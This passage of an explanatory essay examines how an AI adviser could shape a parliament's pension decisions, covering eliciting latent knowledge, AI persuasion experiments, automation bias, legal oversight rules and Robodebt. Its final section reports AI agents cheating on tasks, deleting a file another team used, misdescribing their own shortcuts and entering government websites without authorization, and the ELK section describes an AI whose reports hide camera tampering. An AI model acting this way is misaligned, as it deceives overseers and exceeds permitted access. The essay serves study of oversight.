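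The theory assumes that the adviser commits to an investigation before knowing its result. Wolitzky notes that this is often unrealistic, since a human adviser can quietly drop a test that goes badly. The assumption is more realistic for software, because parliament can fix the list of tests in advance and have the system log every run. Whoever writes that list then has the prosecutor's power to influence the decision by choosing what is tested.

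### Predicting what people will see

In both models, the adviser has a preference about the decision. An AI with no such preference could still mislead parliament if its training taught it to give answers that look right to people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They imagine an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, together with a planner that looks for actions leading to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The AI may represent the tampering internally, but the pictures it predicts look fine.

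The obvious solution is to train a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer questions about what is going on. Engineers can reward correct answers only when they know the answers themselves. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the AI predicts, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the pictures. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the worry that a search for any reporter that fits the training data will find the human simulator.

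Suppose the official poverty survey covers only people in their own homes, and one pension package is so harsh that many poor pensioners move into hostels. The survey will then show less poverty. An AI could foresee both the move and the better figures. If it answered as a human simulator, it would report that poverty falls, because an official reading the survey would think so. Unlike in an ordinary forecasting error, the system has the right prediction but doesn't pass it on.

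The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One group of entries, described in the centre's *ELK prize results*, would use pairs of situations that look identical on camera, such as one where a diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must answer both the same way, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason. The centre's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes learning what normally happens inside the AI when it predicts a safe diamond, and raising an alarm when it predicts the same picture for a different reason. This is meant to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. The alarm would be useful even if it couldn't explain what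 was wrong.

As of 2026 this problem has no accepted general solution, so a system's good answers to questions people can check are limited evidence about its answers to questions they can't. Current systems aren't necessarily human simulators, and engineers can catch particular cases by testing a system on questions whose answers they have hidden from it.

### How far AI can shift political opinions

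Experiments on persuasion show how strongly an AI's descriptions can affect people who are free to disagree. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

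Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points, and those told to appeal to people's moral values moved it by less than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion had a larger effect, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

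Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Of the 466,769 claims checked, 81% were rated accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system designed purely to persuade would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. So engineers who train a pension AI until members find its briefings convincing could make it less accurate without meaning to.

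In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion in real election campaigns. As Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. A senior author told AFP that about one in ten respondents in those countries switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

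Chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models, although all had instructions to stick to the facts. A pension AI could also describe one kind of package less accurately than another, even if nobody biased it on purpose.

By 2026 AI was also more persuasive than the best human persuaders available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with groups that included champion debaters and professional canvassers. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

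A member can be persuaded without losing control. If she changes her mind after reading an accurate fact, she is responding to a good reason, as the tracking condition requires. But participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

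### Bias that people don't notice

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A parliament would expect its pension AI to be neutral, so experiments with hidden bias are closer to the parliament's situation.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to play a mayor who divides money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with an AI and then made a final decision. The researchers had secretly given some of the AIs a liberal or a conservative slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative AI cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

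The AIs didn't differ significantly in their persuasive techniques. They stressed different aspects of the decision, such as security or fairness, much as a pension summary can focus on either solvency or poverty. Just over half of the people with a biased AI recognised the bias. Recognising the bias made no significant difference to its effect, though the sample was small for testing this.

An AI can influence people even when it only helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested text for one side shifted both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 participants, on issues such as the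 death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Legislators who use the pension AI to draft speeches and amendments could therefore absorb its slant outside any formal briefing.

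### From the laboratory to a vote

The effects will probably be smaller in real politics. The researchers paid participants for their attention, while real voters can close the chat and will hear from the other side. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the contest with expert persuaders five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Legislators also answer to parties, voters and colleagues, and most will know more about pensions than the average participant.

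Shifts in opinion also don't translate directly into action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions and give money to the organizations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized. So nobody can simply convert a 10-point shift in opinion into a number of votes in parliament.

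Some features of a parliament would make the problem worse, though. The AI would have little difficulty getting members' attention, because reading the description is part of their job. The fading of persuasive effects would also matter less, since members may vote within days of the briefing, and the law stays in force after their opinions have drifted back. The AI may also need to persuade only a few members, such as 11 if a package is about to fail by 310 votes to 290.

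### Summaries of what the public thinks

Governments also use AI to describe citizens' views to officials. In May 2025 the British government announced the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. The Scottish Government had used it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the output, and the British government reported that the results were close to the officials' own. It hoped the tool would save up to 75,000 days of work a year.

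This is a sensible use of AI. Officials have always had to summarise consultations, and a tired official near the end of 2,000 responses may do it badly. But like the Habermas Machine, such a tool turns many opinions into one short text, which can easily leave out a point that few people make. A rare response may be the most useful, because a consultation isn't a vote. If a single roofer explains why an exemption for manual workers won't work in practice, the point matters even if nobody else mentions it.

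Officials can detect many omissions by reading a random sample of the responses. If 40 of 2,000 responses raise a point, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. If only five people raise it, the chance is about 23%. A better safeguard for rare points is to have the AI list every distinct argument, however few people made it, with a link to the original.

The responses may already be distorted if citizens used AI to write them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and the help changed how readers perceived the writers and their views. A government that reads an AI summary of AI-written responses therefore sees people's opinions after AI has shaped the wording twice.

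### Rival advisers

One remedy is to consult a second AI with the opposite bias. In theory this can work perfectly, because Parliament could announce that if the two reports disagree, it will do something both AIs dislike. Neither AI then gains by lying while the other tells the truth. But two honest forecasts will nearly always differ a little, and this rule would punish the AIs for that. Lu (2017) looked for results that still hold when honest reports differ slightly, and found that even several advisers can't convey the whole truth. Parliament does best with advisers whose biases are small and opposite.

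Rival AI advisers still help in practice, because each has a reason to point out what the other left out. If one reports an average pension of 21,000, the other can add that half of pensioners will get 16,000. But rivals can't make members better at judging the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that when both sides of an argument use the most capable AI, power may pass to its suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Two advisers built on the same company's model would protect members much less than two from companies with different interests.

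### Open records

Parliament could also make the simulation's raw outputs public. Members wouldn't read 11.2 billion figures, but a union, a university or an opposition party could search them for whatever the summary omits. This changes the cheap-talk problem, because outsiders could then verify some of the AI's statements.

When members can verify the forecasts an AI publishes, they also have reason to assume that a withheld one is bad. Suppose forecasts of pensioner poverty are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 10%, and the AI publishes only those below 5%. Members will guess that an unpublished forecast is about 7.5%, so the AI makes a better impression by publishing any forecast below that. Members will then expect the forecasts still unpublished to average about 8.75%, and in theory this continues until nearly every forecast is public. This works only if members know that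 a forecast exists. Parliament should therefore set a standard table of results for every package, so that members notice any blank and count it against the package.

Outside analysts need time, computing power, and probably an AI of their own to search the records. Raw outputs also don't solve the problem of latent knowledge. If the simulation records only what the poverty survey will show, the pensioners in hostels will be missing from the raw data as well as the summary.

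A simpler rule would limit the length of the AI's briefings. The AI lost its advantage over human debaters when it was held to human speed and length, so the limit would probably make it less persuasive and leave fewer claims to check. But a shorter briefing omits more, so the limit works best alongside an open record.

### AI that corrects people's mistakes

Human descriptions are often worse than an AI's. Ministers exaggerate, newspapers oversimplify, and members may arrive at the debate with false beliefs about public finance. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans who held a common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discuss it with ChatGPT for three rounds. When participants received no warning about bias in ChatGPT, their agreement with the misconception fell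 by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who had held it strongly, 34% fully reversed their view.

The experiment measured how far views moved towards the consensus of academic economists, which is a better guide on some of these questions than on others. The result is still evidence that an AI could better inform legislators and anyone else who might otherwise rely on a party briefing.

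Some participants first read that ChatGPT had a bias against their party. The strongest version of this warning cut the correction by 28%. These participants wrote and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI. The warning also lowered support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy. In another 2026 study, *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who trusted AI less saw an automated fact-checker as more biased. A party that dislikes an accurate forecast could therefore reduce its influence by attacking the AI's neutrality, without finding an error in the forecast.

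## Approving: when the human decision becomes a formality

A vote for a pension package affects policy only if members would have voted differently on a worse one. A parliament that passes whatever the AI proposes has the same legal powers as one that studies every proposal, so nobody can tell the two apart by reading the constitution.

### An amateur facing an expert

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described the same problem with trained officials instead of an AI. In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he compared the political master to a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected parliament, or even a people that could hold referendums and dismiss officials. Even when Frederick the Great, the absolute monarch of Prussia, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom,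 his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Weber added that officials keep their knowledge secret and resist when a parliament tries to learn the facts by its own means, such as an inquiry. A constitutional king often had more influence over his officials than an absolute monarch did, because he learned things from public criticism that they didn't tell him. A pension AI would have the same advantage as the officials even if it kept no secrets, since members couldn't read its 11.2 billion figures. But unions, universities and rival models could help members as public criticism helped the king.

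Weber held that being indispensable does not by itself give anyone power. Slaves were indispensable to economies that ran on slave labour, but they didn't rule those economies. So Parliament's dependence on the AI's forecasts doesn't settle who decides, which depends on how often members know enough to disagree.

### How often the adviser decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this situation. A principal, such as a parliament, has the formal authority to choose a project. An agent, such as the AI, investigates the projects and recommends one. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would do, and the agent has probability e. There are three possible results.

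1. **The principal knows the facts (probability E).** She picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends.
2. **Only the agent knows them (probability (1 − E) × e).** He recommends his own favourite, and she approves it.
3. **Neither knows them (probability (1 − E) × (1 − e)).** They do nothing.

The principal has a good reason to approve a project she can't judge. Some projects would be very bad for her, so she dare not pick one blindly, but the agent's favourite is usually of some use to her because their interests partly overlap. The agent's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability

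(1 − E) × e

Suppose parliament learns the facts about 10% of decisions and the AI about 90%. The AI's proposal then determines the outcome 81% of the time. If parliament's share falls to 1% and the AI's rises to 99%, that figure becomes 98%, although parliament still has the legal right to decide. The AI's "favourite" may simply be the package with the highest score.

E can fall this far without members becoming lazier. If a committee has 1,000 hours a year and needs 100 hours to check a proposal properly, it can check ten proposals a year. That is one in ten if the AI sends 100, and one in a hundred if it sends 1,000. Aghion and Tirole find that overloaded principals endorse more projects that aren't the best for them. Urgency has a similar effect, because a principal who loses money by waiting makes only a brief check. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose proposal doesn't suit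 the principal might delay it to escape scrutiny. Members should therefore look harder at a package that arrives just before a deadline.

### When deference serves parliament

Losing real authority can still leave parliament better off. Let B be the value to parliament of the package it would choose if it knew everything, and let α be the share of that value it gets from the AI's favourite. Leaving out the cost of checking, parliament can expect

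E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The table shows the result when B is 100.

| Shared interests (α) | E = 0.1 and e = 0.9 | E = 0.01 and e = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82.9 | 89.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 26.2 | 20.6 |

The AI's proposal determines the outcome 81% of the time in the middle column and 98% in the last, whatever the value of α. Although members check a better-informed AI less, they gain from it if its aims are close to parliament's and lose if its aims are far from them.

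A sensible parliament will also check less as the AI improves. In the model, learning the facts is worth (1 − α × e) × B to the principal, here parliament, where e is the probability that the agent knows the facts. With α at 0.9 and B at 100, that is 55 if the agent knows the facts half the time, but only 11 if the agent knows them 99% of the time. Checking less is therefore rational, provided parliament knows α. But members learn about α largely by checking proposals, so a parliament that has stopped checking could miss a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 after a software update.

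According to Aghion and Tirole, one benefit of a busy boss is that subordinates work harder when they expect nobody to overrule them. This applies poorly to an AI, which can investigate just as thoroughly when it expects parliament to overrule it.

Parliament can also use its formal authority when it knows very little. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one project would harm the principal and the agent can prove what each project does. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful one. Parliament could likewise reject any package without checkable evidence that it balances and that no pension will fall below a set minimum next year. The rule would be much weaker for claims about poverty in 2060, because the AI can't prove a forecast.

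### What reviewers do with machine recommendations

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal defers only when that is her best choice. Real people may accept a machine's wrong recommendation even when they could have found the mistake, a tendency known as automation bias.

Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidelines that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably do what these policies required. He argued that the policies could even cause harm, because they made faulty systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame low-level staff for errors.

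Some newer evidence supports him. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2025, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

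But not all studies find automation bias. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Some of the bias may therefore come from people having little reason to care about the answer. Members of parliament do have a reason to care about pensions, so they may be less prone to it, although expertise did not protect the radiologists.

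Reliance on a machine can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software for a time miscalculated some of the risk scores used by staff who screen reports of child neglect. The staff often overrode the wrong scores because they had other information about the families.

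Poland had a much worse experience. In 2014 its job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 facts about each person. The group determined what help someone could apply for, and the third group, about 30% of the unemployed, got little in practice. Clerks had the final say, yet early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider the result, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The rules also made it hard to change a person's group, according to HIIG, a German research institute.

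In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so satisfaction with the program probably doesn't explain why there were so few overrides.

### Handing over judgement in everyday conversations

People also hand over judgement when nobody has asked them to approve anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI, Claude, during one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values. By this definition, someone who knows the facts and chooses to defer to good advice is still in control.

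One of their examples resembles a legislator's position. A person who wants to protect a forest knows that a building project would destroy it, but is short of time and asks an AI to write a comment for the public consultation. If the comment misstates the person's view, submitting it does not express that view, even though the person understood the facts and had a firm opinion.

Sharma and colleagues used another AI to rate the conversations and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer. With moderate risks included, the share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". They found distorted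 beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never tell it.

The low overall rates suggest that people who use AI don't generally stop thinking for themselves. But the risk is higher where values matter, as they do in pension policy. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. So high satisfaction among pension members would be poor evidence that they were in control, and developers who trained a pension AI on members' ratings might reward briefings that do most of the members' thinking for them.

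### What a low override rate means

A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention. If reviewers never reject a correct result, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. Poland's rate of about 1% could therefore come from very different situations.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Override rate |
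|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |

A low rejection rate can even be a sign of strong control. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent who expects a refusal may not make the proposal at all, so counts of refusals have to allow for this self-censorship. If the AI has learned that parliament rejects any package with pensions below 20,000, it may stop offering such packages, and parliament then gets its way on pensions without having to reject anything. High rates are ambiguous too, since reviewers may be correcting the system or rejecting good advice out of prejudice.

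Planted errors can separate these cases. A supervisor adds 100 files with known mistakes to the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they catch. If they catch five, their catch rate is about 5%, so an override rate of 1% suggests that about 20% of the real recommendations are wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may catch every arithmetic error but still miss an unrealistic assumption about jobs.

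Researchers can learn more by recording what people think before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public and people from the United States Military Academy classified aircraft in ten scenarios. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. This design can reveal who gives up a correct answer because of bad advice and who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about doctors who examine tissue samples, recommends counting the correct first judgements that people abandon because of a wrong recommendation. This count leaves out mistakes they would have made anyway.

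Parliament passes too few pension reforms to measure reliably how often members override the AI, so it would have to test them in other ways. An independent office could give a committee six packages, one with a planted fault, such as a forecast that every older worker finds a job. Members would know that such tests happen but not when, and the office would reveal the fault before any vote. It could also ask a second committee to assess the same packages without seeing the AI's ranking. If both committees reached the same decision for similar reasons, the first probably wasn't just following the ranking. If their decisions differed, members would still have to find out whether the first committee had learned something from the ranking or been misled by it.

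### Where European law draws the line

European law has had to decide when a person's approval counts as a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might try to avoid it by employing someone to click "approve". Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

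In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank had then refused to lend to her. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real as well as formal authority.

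The EDPS takes a similar approach, though it offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation. It says that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is making the decisions and arrange its oversight accordingly. This would reverse the usual burden of proof. A pension office, for example, would have to show that its officials really make the decisions, and their right to say no would not be enough.

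Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as decisions on public benefits. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous checks on how well human control works. Planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch would be one way to do this.

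These rules would help a roofer whose disability claim the pension AI rejected. They would do little to protect parliament's vote on the reform, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include advice to legislatures. A parliament that wanted the same protection for its own votes would have to write it into its rules of procedure.

### More time, first judgements and reasons

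Giving reviewers more time is the most obvious remedy, and it helps only if they can do something with that time. The Polish clerks clearly needed more, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. A member will learn little from another month with the same briefing, but a week with an independent team that can rerun the model might change her vote.

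It may be better to ask for fewer approvals. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise, and argue that organisations need to know how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Parliament could vote on the main rules of the pension scheme, let the AI settle routine matters within them, and have auditors check a random sample. This fits Aghion and Tirole's finding that a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to her. But members, not the AI, must decide which matters are routine, because the AI could label an important change as a technical adjustment.

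Random audits work best against faults that parliament can define in advance, such as withholding a forecast. Suppose the AI's developer could gain 1 million from a hidden fault, and auditors would find it one time in ten. A fine of more than 10 million would remove the expected gain. Audits and fines don't help with choosing the best package, because nobody can define a wrong choice in advance.

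Another remedy is to record people's judgements before they see the AI's recommendation. Each member could write down the highest contribution rate and the lowest pension she would accept. If the AI then changed her mind, the change would be obvious, and she would have to explain it, at least to herself. This wouldn't prevent the AI from influencing her, though. In the experiment with the biased budget advisers, participants proposed their own split of the money first and still moved several points towards the AI's side. Recording a first judgement also takes time, and people may cling to a poor one out of pride. It is probably worth doing for a pension reform but not for thousands of routine payments.

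Most systems make it easier to approve than to refuse. If a clerk has to justify only her refusals, agreeing with the machine saves her work and protects her from blame. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra effort matters. Requiring reasons for approvals too would remove this difference, but members might write stock phrases or ask the AI to write the reasons for them. It would be more useful to require each member who votes for a package to name the assumption she most doubts and say how wrong it would have to be for her to vote no. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, so parliament should test it with planted errors before relying on it. Supervisors would also have to treat a mistaken approval as seriously as a mistaken refusal.

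Green would put less weight on individual reviewers. Under his proposal, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. It can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the justification and evidence. Poland's experience supports him. Clerks rejected fewer than one result in a hundred, while campaigners, state auditors and the human rights commissioner criticized the system as a whole. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the program could use, and the government then agreed to scrap it.

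## Carrying out the decision and reporting the results

After the vote, someone still has to apply the pension law to 28 million people. If parliament raises the retirement age by sixteen months but exempts anyone with "a long career in heavy work", the exemption's wording leaves the AI at least five choices.

1. **Who qualifies.** A roofer may have spent twenty years on roofs and ten in the office.
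2. **What counts as proof.** Some employers closed decades ago and left no payslips. The AI could accept a former colleague's statement or refuse the claim.
3. **How to fill gaps in the records.** It could estimate the missing years from an average or leave them out.
4. **Whose claim comes first.** It could start with the oldest claims, the poorest claimants or the easiest cases.
5. **What to do about overpayments.** It could demand the money at once, spread the repayments over years or write them off.

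This is execution discretion, and it can involve a lot of money. Each exempt person costs the scheme 30,000 a year: 22,000 in pension payments and 8,000 in lost contributions. If a strict reading exempts 120,000 people and a generous one 180,000, the generous reading costs 1.8 billion more a year.

### Why parliament may not correct the executor

Parliament could pass a new law if it disliked the AI's reading. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, published in 1989, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained why legislators often can't agree to do so. Suppose any new pension law needs the support of two parties. One wants 120,000 exemptions and the other 180,000, and both voted for the vague wording expecting about 150,000. If the AI exempts 175,000 people, the first party will want to tighten the law, but the second will refuse because 175,000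 is closer to the number it wants. The AI can choose any number between 120,000 and 180,000 without both parties agreeing to change it. This can happen even if the AI has no agenda and just habitually reads vague words one way.

Because punishing an agency afterwards is difficult, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast expected legislators to control it through procedures fixed in advance, such as rules about evidence. Among these rules, the burden of proof matters a great deal. American law makes drug companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. A 1976 law on industrial chemicals instead made the regulator prove that a chemical was dangerous, and the regulator restricted very few chemicals. Legislators could likewise decide in a pension law whether a missing payslip counts for or against the claimant.

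Before the vote, parliament could have the AI apply the draft wording to every worker's record and report how many would be exempt, which no ministry could do. Both parties would then know what they were agreeing to, but they might no longer agree, because vague wording sometimes makes a compromise possible.

### From judging cases to designing systems

In 2002 the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed this kind of discretion in the handling of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once met people and judged their cases. Later they filled in forms on a screen, and the software limited what they could decide. Eventually the computers handled nearly every case alone. A camera photographed a speeding car, and software found the owner and sent the fine. The discretion had moved to the lawyers and programmers who turned the law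 into code and settled the meaning of a term for everybody at once.

A modern AI could bring back some individual judgement, because it can read both a database and a roofer's letter. It would also treat two roofers with the same career alike, which officials in different towns often fail to do. But a faulty reading in a national system affects every claimant on the same day, many more people than a prejudiced official in one office would affect.

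### Robodebt

One such design choice did serious damage in Australia. The country pays unemployment and other benefits fortnightly and reduces them according to what the person earned in that fortnight, but its tax office held annual totals. Officials had long compared the two sets of figures to find people who might have under-reported their income, then checked with employers. From 2015 the Department of Human Services automated this work in a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. The department sent people letters telling them to explain any discrepancy, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the system spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

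A simplified example shows the fault. A woman earns 1,600 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims 600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150, but she earns nothing while she claims, so she owes nothing. Spread over the whole year, however, her income looks like 800 a fortnight, and the system calculates a debt of

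(800 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = 4,225 dollars

The method works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their incomes are unsteady. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year. People who received one had to prove they did not owe the money.

The government unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. It conceded a test case in November 2019 and began refunding the money the next year. It settled a class action for 112 million, and in 2025 agreed to pay another 475 million.

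A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard evidence linking the scheme to at least two suicides. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal that reached cabinet said no new law was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. When members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the method in 2017, the department did not appeal to a higher, public forum, so few others heard of the rulings. Officials also misled the ombudsman who investigated. The scheme saved about 406 million dollars and cost about 971 million.

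Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and people designed and defended it. A capable AI might have noticed that averages fail for casual workers, and could have collected the payslips itself. The case is therefore only weak evidence against AI, though it is strong evidence that whoever or whatever carries out a policy shouldn't report on its own work. Ministers had chosen the outcome of recovering overpayments, and they depended on the departments running the scheme to tell them whether it was lawful and successful. The commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions and that an independent body audit them.

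### Do AI agents keep to their instructions?

Robodebt's software did what its designers told it to do, but AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes don't follow their instructions. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A pension AI told to clear a backlog could similarly reject every claim with a missing document.

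Agents' reports of their own conduct are also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took banned shortcuts in security tests. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some cases.

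In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved Astra, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization.

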